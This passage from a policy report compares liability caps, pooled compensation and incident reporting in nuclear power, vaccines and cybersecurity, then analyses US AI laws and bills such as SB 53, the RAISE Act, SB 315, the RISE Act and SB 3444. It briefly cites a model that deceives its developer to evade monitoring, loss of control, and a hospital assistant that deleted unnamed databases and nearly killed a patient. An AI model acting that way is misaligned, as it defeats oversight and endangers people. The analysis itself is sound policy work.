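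Congress has already treated warnings and incident reports differently in cybersecurity. In 2022 it passed a law requiring certain operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents and ransom payments to CISA. The Congressional Research Service contrasts this occasional, one-way reporting of past events with the continual exchange of warnings under the 2015 Act. The 2022 law also keeps the reports themselves out of evidence in court. If the government had learned everything it needed to know about attacks from warnings, it would have had less need to make victims report.

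An AI centre could copy this division, with a voluntary exchange for warnings about attacks and a separate duty for developers to report their own serious failures. The experience of the DHS service suggests that the exchange should spend money on recruiting members and adding context to their warnings. A privately run centre could also require members to contribute, since the ban on such conditions applies only to federal agencies.

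Antitrust law could cause more difficulty for AI than it has for cybersecurity. Two developers that swap hostile internet addresses are well within the 2015 exemption. But if they agree to delay new models until they correct a dangerous flaw that their agents share, they are limiting what they sell, and a customer or rival might call the agreement illegal. Even the generous 1998 exemption did not cover agreements to fix output. A centre could reduce the legal risk by circulating the technical finding and letting each developer decide whether to delay, but then a cautious developer might lose business to one that did not wait.

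## Limited liability and pooled compensation for nuclear accidents and vaccine injuries

Every company that runs a nuclear power plant in the United States belongs to the same organisation for sharing safety information, but few companies use the DHS service for cyber warnings, which is also voluntary. Money may explain part of the difference, because federal law would make the owners of every reactor help pay for a serious accident at any one of them. The same law caps the total they must pay. Makers of childhood vaccines are protected differently. A tax on each dose funds compensation for people the vaccines injure, and those people have little chance of winning a lawsuit against the manufacturer.

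### Who pays after a nuclear accident

In the 1950s, companies hesitated to build reactors because nobody knew how much they might owe after an accident. According to the Department of Energy (2021), the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 was designed to guarantee money for victims and to encourage private investment by limiting the industry's liability. Congress has since extended the Act to the end of 2065.

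The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives the current order of payment. (The Commission, or NRC, licenses and inspects American reactors.)

| Step | Who pays | Maximum | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The insurers of the site where the accident happened | $500 million | $0.5 billion |
| 2 | The owners of all 95 reactors in the pool, about $158 million per reactor | $15.0 billion | $15.5 billion |
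| 3 | The same owners, through a 5 percent surcharge of about $7.9 million per reactor | $0.75 billion | $16.3 billion |
| 4 | Whoever Congress decides | Not fixed | Not fixed |

Suppose an accident does $4 billion of damage to people and property outside the plant. The insurers pay the first $500 million, and the reactor owners pay the other $3.5 billion, at about $37 million per reactor. A company with 20 undamaged reactors therefore pays about $737 million, while the company that had the accident pays about $37 million if it owns only one reactor.

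Owners pay these contributions in annual instalments of no more than about $25 million per reactor, so collecting the full amount would take over six years. Once payments pass 15 percent of the available money, a federal court must approve a plan for deciding which claims come first. If damages exceed the cap, the Act commits Congress to consider further relief, but the Congressional Research Service notes that the Act does not specify a source for the money.

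Operators also agree in advance to waive certain defences if the NRC declares an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", which requires a large release of radiation and substantial damage outside the plant. Operators then cannot argue that they took reasonable care or that the victim was partly to blame. They also cannot object that a lawsuit is late if the victim filed it within three years of learning of the injury and its cause. The result is close to strict liability. Victims still have to prove that the accident caused their injury, but not that the operator was careless, so an operator's frank account of its own mistakes would add little to their case.

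The largest test of the Act so far came in March 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. Insurers were ready to pay by the time the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave the area. They advanced living expenses to evacuated families, some of whom later returned what they had not spent, and reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. These payments, a class-action settlement for economic losses, and legal costs came to about $71 million. ProgramBusiness' *III Insurance for Nuclear Accidents* reports that all of this money came from the first layer of insurance, which then held $140 million, so other operators paid nothing.

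The scheme paid hotel bills within days, but people who blamed the accident for later illnesses had a much harder time getting compensation. The NRC decided that the accident was not an extraordinary nuclear occurrence, so the operator kept its defences. About 2,000 people sued. The scheme did not make it any easier to prove what had caused an illness, and the courts rejected the test cases because the plaintiffs could not show that they had received a harmful dose. The last of the litigation ended in 2003, 24 years after the accident.

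### Why operators watch one another

Eighteen months before the accident at Three Mile Island, the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The operators there also misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water, but the reactor was running at low power and came to no serious harm. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors urged his colleagues to warn other customers, but the warning never reached Three Mile Island. As with the two airline crews in 1974, sharing information about a near miss could have prevented a later accident.

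Later in 1979 the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit that collects and circulates reports of such events. It also sends teams that include staff from other companies to evaluate each plant about every two years, and keeps their findings private. Claims Journal (2010) reports that chief executives must attend a meeting about the evaluations, where those with poorly performing plants answer to their peers. The chairman of one power company said he always knew what was happening at its two nuclear reactors but knew less about two of its coal-fired units.

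INPO now also follows plants between visits. In American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place explains that staff can use data on components, power output and the number of events to compare their own reactors with one another and with the rest of the industry. If INPO finds a large enough gap, it records the gap as an area for improvement.

Shared liability gives operators a financial reason to support inspections of one another's plants. Suppose a badly run plant has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an accident that would cost the pool $10 billion. Each reactor's share would be about $105 million, so the owner of one other reactor would lose an average of $105,000 a year, too little to justify paying for its own inspectors. The owners of all 94 other reactors would together lose an average of $9.9 million a year, enough to justify a very thorough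 inspection. INPO lets them share the cost and gives them access to the plant.

The blogger Jack Devanney argues that INPO was created because Three Mile Island made operators realise that they were insuring each other. The timing fits this theory poorly, because Congress had introduced the shared contributions in 1975, four years before the accident. The maximum was then only $5 million per reactor, and nobody had to pay it after Three Mile Island. Operators had more reason to fear that a second meltdown would turn the public and regulators against all nuclear power. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's description of INPO mentions the industry's recognition that any one utility's actions affect the rest, which is consistent with either explanation.

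The price of insurance is probably a weaker influence. Liability cover for a site with one reactor costs about $1.1 million a year on average, which is roughly what a 1,000-megawatt reactor earns in a day if electricity sells for $45 per megawatt-hour. Avoiding one day's shutdown is therefore worth more than a large discount on the premium. Access to insurance matters more than its price, because the NRC requires each site to carry at least $1.06 billion of cleanup cover and only one insurer sells it. According to Devanney, a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insured.

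Regulators can also close a plant. In 1987 the NRC shut down Peach Bottom, in Pennsylvania, after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had criticised the plant's managers privately for years without getting them to change. After the shutdown, it took its complaints to the owner's board, and the two most senior executives soon left. Pressure from other operators seems to have worked much better once the regulator had acted.

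*The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), from the industry's trade association, NEI, attributes two decades of improvement to causes including the companies' own safety culture, a strong NRC, INPO, and rules that focus on the largest risks. Shared liability was in place throughout, so it cannot explain the improvement by itself. It may have helped keep every operator in INPO, but there is no comparison group of operators without shared liability to test this.

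### The fight over INPO's reports

In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, part of Public Citizen, used the Freedom of Information Act to ask the NRC for INPO's analyses of significant events at nuclear plants, which are separate from the plant evaluations. Public Citizen is one of the nonprofits now suing five AI companies. According to the D.C. Circuit's *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Com'n* (1992), the analyses depended on candid comments from plant employees. INPO gave the analyses to the NRC voluntarily, on condition that the NRC would not share them without permission.

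The NRC refused the request, relying on an exemption for confidential business information. To use it, the agency had to show that disclosure would either make such information harder to get in the future or seriously harm the supplier's competitive position. According to the Department of Justice's *New Leading Case Under Exemption 4* (1992), a trial court twice ruled for the NRC, and a panel of appeal judges twice asked for better evidence that disclosure would cause harm.

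In August 1992 the full appeals court ended the dispute by changing the test. It held, seven to four, that information a company supplies voluntarily is confidential if the company would not normally release it to the public. The NRC therefore never had to prove that publicity would make plant employees less candid, so the case is poor evidence that it would.

Critical Mass had warned that agencies and companies could use such a rule to hide information by agreeing to call a report voluntary even when the agency could have demanded it. The majority replied that the public-records law does not require an agency to use its powers in the way that reveals the most to the public.

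The Supreme Court went further in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), a case about grocery sales. According to Justia's summary, the Court held that commercial information is confidential if its owner actually keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy. Companies no longer have to show that publication would harm them competitively, even if they were required to supply the information. A plaintiff can still seek the same report in discovery.

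### How the vaccine programme pays

In the early 1980s, parents sued the makers of a whooping cough vaccine that they blamed for brain damage, and some manufacturers stopped producing it. Congress feared shortages, so in 1986 it created the no-fault programme described in the Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026). The programme covers 16 vaccines, mostly ones that the government recommends for children or pregnant women, and a tax of $0.75 per dose funds the awards.

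Suppose a pharmacist gives a woman a flu vaccine too high in the arm and injures her shoulder. To get compensation, she goes through these steps:

1. She files a petition within three years of her first symptoms. Her opponent is the US health secretary, not the pharmacist or the manufacturer.
2. Government doctors check her records against the Vaccine Injury Table, a list of injuries and the period within which each must appear. If her injury matches, the law presumes that the vaccine caused it. If not, she has to show that it probably did, with a medical theory, a logical sequence of cause and effect, and suitable timing.
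3. She and the government settle, or a special master decides the case. Special masters work like judges, in an office attached to the US Court of Federal Claims.
4. She accepts the award and gives up the right to sue, or rejects it and goes to court. She can also withdraw and sue if she has no decision after 240 days.

An award covers medical care, lost earnings and up to $250,000 for pain and suffering, but it cannot include punitive damages. If a patient dies, the family receives $250,000. The programme pays lawyers separately, even for a losing petition if it was brought in good faith and had a reasonable basis.

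If she does sue, the law bars damages for unavoidable side effects, and the Supreme Court held in 2011 that this rules out any claim that a vaccine's design was defective. She could still sue over a contaminated batch or an inadequate warning. A warning that follows federal rules counts as adequate unless she has strong evidence of carelessness. A manufacturer loses this presumption, and its protection from punitive damages, if it defrauded regulators or wrongfully withheld safety information from them.

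By August 2026, people had filed 30,096 vaccine injury petitions, according to *Data & Statistics* (2026) from HRSA, the health agency that runs the programme. Of the 26,670 decided, almost exactly half led to compensation. Recent petitions have succeeded more often. *Report from the Department of Justice* (Pearlman, 2025) counted 1,713 decided between June 2024 and November 2025, of which about 85 percent succeeded. The overall share is lower partly because the programme dismissed more than 4,300 petitions in 2011 and 2012, mostly from families who blamed vaccines for autism, after special masters had rejected the test cases.

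| Fiscal year | Petitions filed | Awards paid | Average award | Lawyers' share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 803 | 508 | $402,000 | 9% |
| 2025 | 1,300 | 1,037 | $138,000 | 31% |

Most petitions now come from adults who had a flu vaccine, and their injuries are often less serious than those of the children the programme was designed for. Smaller claims still need lawyers and medical records, which may be why legal costs now take almost a third of the money. A decision usually takes two to three years. Congress allows only eight special masters, and in September 2025 they had more than 3,400 petitions waiting.

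### Reports of injuries, and the changes of 2025 and 2026

The 1986 Act also requires vaccine manufacturers and people who give vaccines to report certain injuries, whether or not the patient seeks compensation. The reports go to the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), a national database that accepts reports from anyone and publishes them without names. Doctors have little to lose by reporting, since the Act protects both those who give vaccines and those who make them from lawsuits. But the Act sets no penalty for failing to report, and many injuries go unrecorded.

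A report that someone became ill after a vaccination does not prove that the vaccine caused the illness, but it can still be a useful warning. In 1999, officials noticed 15 reports of bowel obstruction in babies who had received a new rotavirus vaccine. They suspended its use that July, and the manufacturer withdrew it in October after further studies confirmed the danger.

In August 2025 the health department revived a task force on safer childhood vaccines, whose work includes improving reports of bad reactions (Pharmaceutical Executive, 2025). In October 2026 the department proposed paying doctors to report suspected injuries and announced a research clinic for people who believe a vaccine harmed them (CIDRAP, *HHS launches new major vaccine injury initiative*). Payment may lead doctors to report injuries they are now too busy to report, but also illnesses that vaccines did not cause.

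Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who has long falsely linked vaccines to autism, can change the Vaccine Injury Table by regulation. The Congressional Research Service cites news reports that he might try to add autism, a change opponents could challenge in court. Politics also influenced earlier changes. The government added shoulder injuries in 2017, issued a rule removing them in the last days of the first Trump administration, and then cancelled that rule.

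### Why pandemic claims usually fail

COVID-19 vaccines fall under a separate programme for products used in public health emergencies. The programme is based on a 2005 law that gives the makers and users of these products almost complete immunity. An injured person can sue only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct.

| | Vaccine programme | Pandemic programme |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Special masters, with appeals to the courts | HRSA, with no review by a court |
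| Deadline | Three years from the first symptom | One year from receiving the product |
| Proof of cause without a listed injury | More likely than not | Compelling, reliable and valid scientific evidence |
| Pain and suffering | Up to $250,000 | Nothing |
| Lawyers' fees | Paid separately | Not paid |
| Successful decisions | 84% (fiscal 2026, to 1 August) | 2% (2010 to 1 June 2026) |

HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026) lists 14,760 claims, nearly all of them about COVID-19. By June the agency had decided 8,004 claims, found 149 eligible and paid 90. The other 6,756 were awaiting a decision.

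Almost three-quarters of the rejected pandemic claimants missed the deadline or did not send the required records, mistakes that a lawyer would often prevent. The gap in success rates is therefore not a reliable measure of how much weaker pandemic claims are medically. About 8 percent of the claims that HRSA decided on the medical evidence succeeded, which is still far below the rate in the older programme, where many cases are settled without deciding what caused the injury.

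HRSA has also had no list of injuries that it presumes COVID-19 products caused. In July 2026 the health department planned to propose one in November and take comments until January 2027 (CIDRAP's *HHS seeks to add COVID-19 countermeasure injuries to federal compensation program*). People with a listed injury would no longer have to prove that the product caused it. Moving COVID-19 vaccines into the older programme would help claimants more, but Congress would have to pass a law.

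### Whether limited liability is a subsidy

Critics of the nuclear cap call it free insurance. If an accident costs more than $16.3 billion, victims or taxpayers bear the rest, and operators pay no premium for this. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2008 that the benefit was worth about $600,000 a year per reactor. The figure depends heavily on the chance of a disaster that has never happened in the United States. If an accident that exceeds the cap by $60 billion has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening each year, the expected subsidy is $600,000 a year, but if the chance is 1 in 10,000, it is $6 million.

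Defenders of the cap reply that victims are better off with it. The American Nuclear Society, a professional body, argues that the Act provides ready money and a single federal court at very little cost to taxpayers. Even with unlimited liability, an operator worth $5 billion could pay victims at most $5.5 billion, including its insurance, whereas the pool has nearly three times as much.

This is a good argument for pooling compensation but not for capping liability, because a country can do one without the other. Japan requires nuclear operators to carry insurance and sets no limit on what they owe. After the Fukushima disaster in 2011, claims far exceeded what the plant's operator could pay, and the government kept it in business with money that the company and other nuclear operators are supposed to repay over decades. Unlimited liability did not prevent a government rescue, though shareholders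 lost most of their investment.

A pool also needs members who can pay. Some American nuclear plants belong to subsidiaries with few assets, and Riverkeeper (2011), an environmental group, warned that taxpayers might have to cover any contributions these subsidiaries could not afford.

The second objection is that limited liability weakens the incentive to be careful. An operator that causes an accident pays the same into the second layer as blameless operators do, and nothing beyond the cap. The insurance also covers suppliers, so a company that made a faulty valve would not pay victims itself. But the operator still has a reason to be careful, because it would almost certainly lose its reactor and spend years cleaning up, as happened at Three Mile Island. The objection is stronger for a company that could afford to pay more than the cap. It would also be stronger if the scheme were copied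 in an industry like AI, where an accident might leave the company's own property undamaged.

Vaccine makers face even less financial pressure from the compensation scheme, because the tax is $0.75 per dose whether a vaccine injures one person in a million or a hundred. The case for subsidising them is stronger, though, because vaccination protects people who never pay for it and a shortage would put them at risk, whereas a power company's customers can buy electricity from other sources. Regulators can also suspend a vaccine quickly without damages suits, as the 1999 withdrawal shows. Congress could restore some of the financial pressure by charging more for vaccines that cause more claims, but companies might then dispute injury reports that they now have little reason to contest.

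### What claims and lawsuits reveal

Nuclear operators must report specified events to the NRC, which publishes most of the reports, so the public can learn about many faults that never hurt anyone. The public cannot see INPO's assessments of which plants are badly run. A lawsuit could expose those assessments, but usually only after an accident, and only for the plant involved. After Three Mile Island, a presidential commission published an account of the ignored Davis-Besse warning within months. The warning came up again in 1982, at the trial of a lawsuit by Three Mile Island's owner against the reactor's designer, and the two companies settled the next year.

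The vaccine programme publishes its decisions and counts claims for each vaccine. HRSA's figures for 2006 to 2024 show 11,050 people compensated and 5.65 billion doses distributed, a rate of nearly two people per million doses, although HRSA states the rate as about one. Neither rate measures how many people vaccines injured, because some injured people never claim and about 60 percent of the awards came from settlements in which the government did not conclude that the vaccine was responsible.

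The programme reveals almost nothing about what a manufacturer knew, because the company is not a party to the case and petitioners have no automatic right to discovery. Hundreds of people who blame Merck's HPV vaccine for chronic illnesses have gone on to sue the company, and those lawsuits gave their lawyers access to internal documents. In March 2025 a federal judge ruled for Merck before any of those cases went to trial, holding that federal law had not allowed the company to add the warnings the plaintiffs wanted.

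In 2010, HRSA staff described 13 similar compensation claims from people whose shoulder pain had begun soon after a vaccination. They suggested that the needle had gone in too high and damaged the joint. The remedy was to teach vaccinators to inject lower in the arm. If these patients had needed to sue, the pattern would probably have been missed, because few could have afforded to sue a pharmacist and separate lawsuits in different states might never have revealed it.

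## United States AI laws and bills on reporting, immunity and liability

Federal law requires vaccine manufacturers to report certain injuries and protects them from most lawsuits. Three states now require frontier AI developers to report certain incidents but give them no such protection. Some legislators elsewhere have proposed immunity for developers that publish safety documents, while others want to expand developers' liability.

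### What three states require after an incident

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has applied since January 2026. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, take effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes all three as versions of the same core template. The Illinois bill passed with support from both parties, by 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*), and the governor signed it on 6 July 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)*).

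The laws cover companies that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million count as large frontier developers and have extra duties, such as publishing a safety framework. All three states use the same definition of a critical safety incident, which has four categories:

- someone steals, alters or gets into a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) without permission, and a death or injury results;
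- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and a death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to produce this behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of property damage. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

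A single injury is enough for the third category, loss of control, but none of the laws defines that term. In the hospital example, the assistant deleted databases that nobody had named, and a patient nearly died. A regulator might call this a loss of control, while the developer would probably call it a malfunction in a tool that the hospital could have switched off. The theft of a model's weights falls outside the first category until someone is hurt, however dangerous the thieves are. The Hugging Face break-in, which also injured nobody, arguably fell outside all four categories.

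| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining that it happened, or after learning enough to reasonably believe so | 72 hours after learning enough to reasonably believe that it happened |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The emergency management agency and the attorney general |
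| Public-records requests | Report exempt | Report exempt | Report exempt |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| First yearly summary for the legislature | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states also require the developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

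What starts a reporting deadline can matter as much as its length. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's original RAISE Act bill in December 2025, she announced changes she had agreed with legislators. Under her memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), the 72 hours ran from the developer's "determination" that an incident had occurred, so a company could have delayed the deadline by putting off that decision. Under the final text, which she signed on 27 March 2026 according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the 72 hours also start when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident occurred.

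The reports are brief. A developer gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. It may amend the report if it learns more, but it does not have to. An engineer at another company would learn little from such a report and is unlikely to see one. California and Illinois let officials pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, and New York lets them inform other government bodies. None of the three states lists other developers as recipients, though they might be able to fix the same flaw in their own models. The yearly summaries combine incidents and remove names, and so few companies are covered that officials may have to leave out most of the useful detail to keep them anonymous.

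The laws are also limited in enforcement and scope. Every frontier developer has to report incidents, but only large ones can be fined, and only the attorney general can sue for the fines. The duty doesn't cover incidents involving a company's smaller models, those below the computing threshold, though California and Illinois encourage companies to report them.

Even for a large developer, the fine is small compared with the damages it might owe. In the starting example for the disclosure rule, concealing an accident cost the company $45 million on average. A 30 percent chance of a $1 million fine raises this to $45.3 million. If a confidential report to the state neither hurts the company's reputation nor warns its customers, the company would report only if filing left its chance of paying $100 million in damages below 45.3 percent, compared with 45 percent without the fine. The company's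 decision therefore depends much more on what a plaintiff can do with the report than on the penalty for not filing it.

### What plaintiffs can do with the reports

None of the three laws restricts the use of incident reports in court or gives a developer a defence for filing one on time. The exemptions from public-records laws stop journalists and lawyers from using those laws to get a report from the agency, but an injured person who sues can still ask the developer for its copy in discovery. Each law also states that it does not "limit any rights or remedies under existing law".

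New York came closest to offering one. Berman and Oberfield (2025) wrote in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* that Hochul had tried to soften liability by letting companies that report distinguish what they controlled from what others controlled. The final text only preserves a large developer's right to argue that another person, entity or factor was responsible for the harm. Developers could already argue this, so the clause adds little, although it may reassure a company lawyer that filing a report does not mean accepting blame.

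The laws may still help plaintiffs indirectly, because they require companies to produce and keep documents. A developer that redacts part of a published safety document must keep the full version for five years. From 2028, Illinois will also require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The auditor can see unredacted material, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The developer must keep the full report for as long as it offers the model, plus five years, whereas an agent's logs may be gone after 30 days.

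*Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies, points out that SB 53 makes the commitments in a developer's framework legally binding. An injured person could cite a broken commitment as evidence of carelessness. In New York and Illinois, they could not sue over the breach itself, because both states' laws say that they create no private right of action. SB 53 has no such provision, though only the attorney general can recover its penalties. A plaintiff who had lost money might therefore try to use a violation of SB 53 as the "unlawful" practice in a claim under California's Unfair Competition Law, much as LASST has done with the computer crime statute.

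Illinois also differs from aviation in who receives reports. Pilots confide in NASA because it cannot punish them, whereas Illinois developers will have to report directly to the attorney general, who can sue large developers for breaking SB 315. In New York, the office that receives a report must consider forwarding it to the attorney general. Letting reports reach the attorney general suits a law meant to hold companies accountable, but it gives developers a reason to report as little as they can.

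### The advice California only partly followed

SB 53 drew on *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Governor Gavin Newsom had commissioned after vetoing an earlier AI safety bill. In it, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommended a government system for reporting harm from AI, but warned that companies and individuals often fail to report even when the law requires it, for example with vaccine reactions. They suggested that reporting works better when everyone has an interest in fixing the problem, or when the law adds "safe harbors or other incentives to report".

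The legislature adopted compulsory reporting without a safe harbour for the companies that report. The study offered little guidance on this point because it did not specify what a safe harbour should cover. Protection from state fines would not reduce victims' compensation, but the fines are so small that it would persuade few companies. Protection from damages claims would attract companies far more, but it would reduce compensation for the people harmed.

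Bommasani and colleagues gave more attention to a safe harbour for outside researchers, which a footnote distinguished from protection for developers. Many AI companies' terms of service prohibit the kind of testing that finds safety flaws, so researchers who do it can lose access to the model or face legal action. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter asking for protection. In the disclosure rule, protecting researchers raises q, the chance that a concealed flaw comes out, and does not affect victims' claims. Protecting developers from damages lowers r, the amount they can expect to pay after disclosing.

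SB 53 does not protect outside researchers either. It protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, if they warn the attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel and a monthly update on what the company has done about the warning. The study raised the question of covering contractors, but this part of the law covers only employees.

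### The RISE Act's offer to developers

The *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, or RISE Act, is a federal bill that Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming proposed in June 2025. It would make a developer immune from civil liability for its product's errors when a "learned professional" uses the product to serve a client. The professional must hold a licence, owe clients a duty of care and exercise independent judgement, as doctors, lawyers and engineers do. To qualify, the developer has to release three things:

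- a model card, which describes the training data, test results, intended uses and limitations;
- the model specification, which includes the hidden instructions that shape the model's answers, any constitution used in training, and the guidance given to people who rate its answers;
- clear documentation telling professionals about known limitations and failure modes.

The developer may redact the specification only to protect trade secrets unrelated to safety, and must justify each redaction in writing. The three states require much less. A hospital's lawyer would not have to sue anyone to read the instructions that an AI medical assistant had been following.

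The immunity does not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct, and people could still sue under state law for fraud or knowing misrepresentation. The immunity would not help the developer in the hospital example, because the administrator who was tidying up databases was not a professional serving a client and the doctor never used the assistant.

Suppose instead that a doctor asks the assistant to summarise a patient's allergies, and it leaves one out. The patient could not sue the developer for negligence. She could sue the doctor, but she would have to prove that a careful doctor would have checked the summary against the full record. If the doctor had taken reasonable care, the patient might get nothing from either of them. Senator Lummis denied that the bill creates blanket immunity and stressed that professionals would remain responsible for verifying the output of AI systems (Office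 of Senator Cynthia Lummis, *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility*, 2025), but that responsibility would help only patients whose doctors were careless.

Unlike most safe harbours for published documents, the RISE Act also deals with flaws that a developer finds later. The developer has 30 days to update its documents after it discovers a new and material failure mode. If it misses this deadline, it loses its immunity only if the missing update causes an injury after the deadline. VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025) omits this condition and reports that a developer that misses the deadline loses its protection. The following results apply to a developer that discovers a flaw on 1 March, has met the other conditions and has not been reckless.

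| Date of the injury | Has the developer updated its documents? | Is it immune? |
|---|---|---|
| 20 March | Not yet | Yes |
| 10 April | No | No, if the missing update caused the injury |
| 10 April | Yes, on 25 March | Yes |

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, advised Lummis's staff on the bill and tentatively endorsed it. VentureBeat reported three reservations from its policy lead, Daniel Kokotajlo. He thought 30 days could be too long in a crisis. He feared companies would redact too much, and suggested making them explain how each redaction serves the public. He also pointed out that a company can keep its specifications secret by accepting liability.

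The opt-out is the hardest of these problems to fix, because the bill offers immunity in exchange for publication, and a developer will refuse if publishing would cost more than immunity would save. Suppose immunity would save one developer $20 million a year in claims from professionals' clients, and another $2 million. If publishing would cost each of them $5 million in lost secrets, only the first will publish. A developer would have almost no reason to take part if few professionals use its model, as when a company keeps a model for its own research, even though that model could be the most dangerous of all. Congress could require all developers to publish the documents and drop the immunity, but the bill would then lose any industry support the immunity had attracted.

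AI Now Institute's *Reject Federal Sandbox and Civil Immunity Bills* opposes the RISE Act because it would stop states from enforcing their own AI laws. The bill would override state-law claims wherever its immunity applied. The American Institute of Physics' tracking page, *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025*, lists no cosponsors for the bill and no action since its introduction.

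### Immunity for the largest disasters in Illinois SB 3444

Illinois's SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would have protected developers from lawsuits over disasters, whereas the RISE Act concerns everyday professional errors. SB 3444 defined a critical harm as one that a frontier model caused or materially enabled, and that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did at least $1 billion of property damage. The harm also had to involve either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

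A developer that had published two documents would have been liable for such a harm only if it had caused it intentionally or recklessly. The first document was a safety and security protocol, covering matters such as testing, risk thresholds and cybersecurity, which the developer had to have followed before releasing the model. The second was a transparency report, published at release, that summarised the test results and the steps taken to address any risks. Developers could redact trade secrets and proprietary information without giving a reason.

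The threshold would have made the rule more lenient as the harm grew, whereas most safety rules become stricter as the possible harm grows. Suppose an AI agent shuts down equipment in several hospitals, seriously injuring 99 people whose damages average $5 million. If they can prove negligence, the developer owes them $495 million. If the agent injures one more person, the harm becomes critical, and a developer that was careless but not reckless owes nothing.

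One argument for treating disasters differently is that no developer could pay for the worst of them, so the threat of unlimited damages adds little deterrence once the company faces bankruptcy. The nuclear industry's liability cap is based partly on this argument. But nuclear operators have to contribute to a pool of about $16 billion before the cap protects them, while SB 3444 set up no fund for victims.

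The bill would also have required less disclosure in exchange for immunity than it seemed to. A developer would not have had to publish anything new if it could not reasonably foresee a material difference between its new model and one it had already evaluated in a similar way. It could also have qualified by complying with another state's substantially similar safety framework. California's SB 53 might well have counted, in which case a company could have received immunity in Illinois by complying with a California law that leaves its liability intact.

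The bill also did not require companies to report incidents. The protocol had to describe how a developer would monitor for critical harm from a model it was running, but immunity depended only on following the protocol before release. A developer that stopped monitoring after release would have lost immunity only if a court considered this reckless. Since recklessness generally means ignoring a known risk, developers would have had some reason to avoid learning about new risks.

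Plaintiffs might still have obtained some documents. The developer's immunity depended on whether it had followed its protocol and whether it had been reckless, and a court could have allowed discovery on both questions before deciding whether to dismiss the case. But an injured person would first have had to find enough facts to make a plausible allegation, which is difficult when most of the facts are in the developer's files.

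OpenAI supported SB 3444 and Anthropic opposed it. Legislators passed SB 315 instead, which requires incident reports and audits and preserves victims' existing rights to sue.

### Proposals to widen liability

Some proposals would make AI companies liable more often. They include Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, the AI Agent Accountability Act from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, and a model bill from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. The model bill would impose strict liability.

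Under strict liability, the hospital's patient would have less need for the documents that companies most want to hide, such as the engineer's memo urging a delay. She would still need the logs to prove that the assistant caused her injury, and the memo might help her win punitive damages. A developer would therefore risk less by writing down its doubts, but more by telling people about injuries they had not noticed.

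A strict rule can also be ineffective against a company that has too little money to pay. In *LawAI’s comments on the Draft Report*, Weil and Arnold (2025) told the California study's team that insurance complements clear tort liability but does not replace it.

Proposals for a national AI law include the FRONTIER Act, a Senate draft based on a duty of care, and a leaked bill by Anthropic. A statutory duty of care may add little, because negligence law already requires developers to take reasonable care not to injure people. It would matter more if the statute also specified what a careful developer does, or let people sue over losses that negligence law does not cover.

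A proposed federal framework, on which the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) commented, would require an evaluation by CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, before a model is released. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluation missed its deadline. The institute thought that liability for severe harms, with no blanket safe harbour, would give the framework's other obligations force, but it called this part the hardest to specify. If the institute is right, adding an immunity like the one in SB 3444 would weaken the tests as well as victims' claims, because a developer could release a model after a worrying result with little fear of paying for a disaster.

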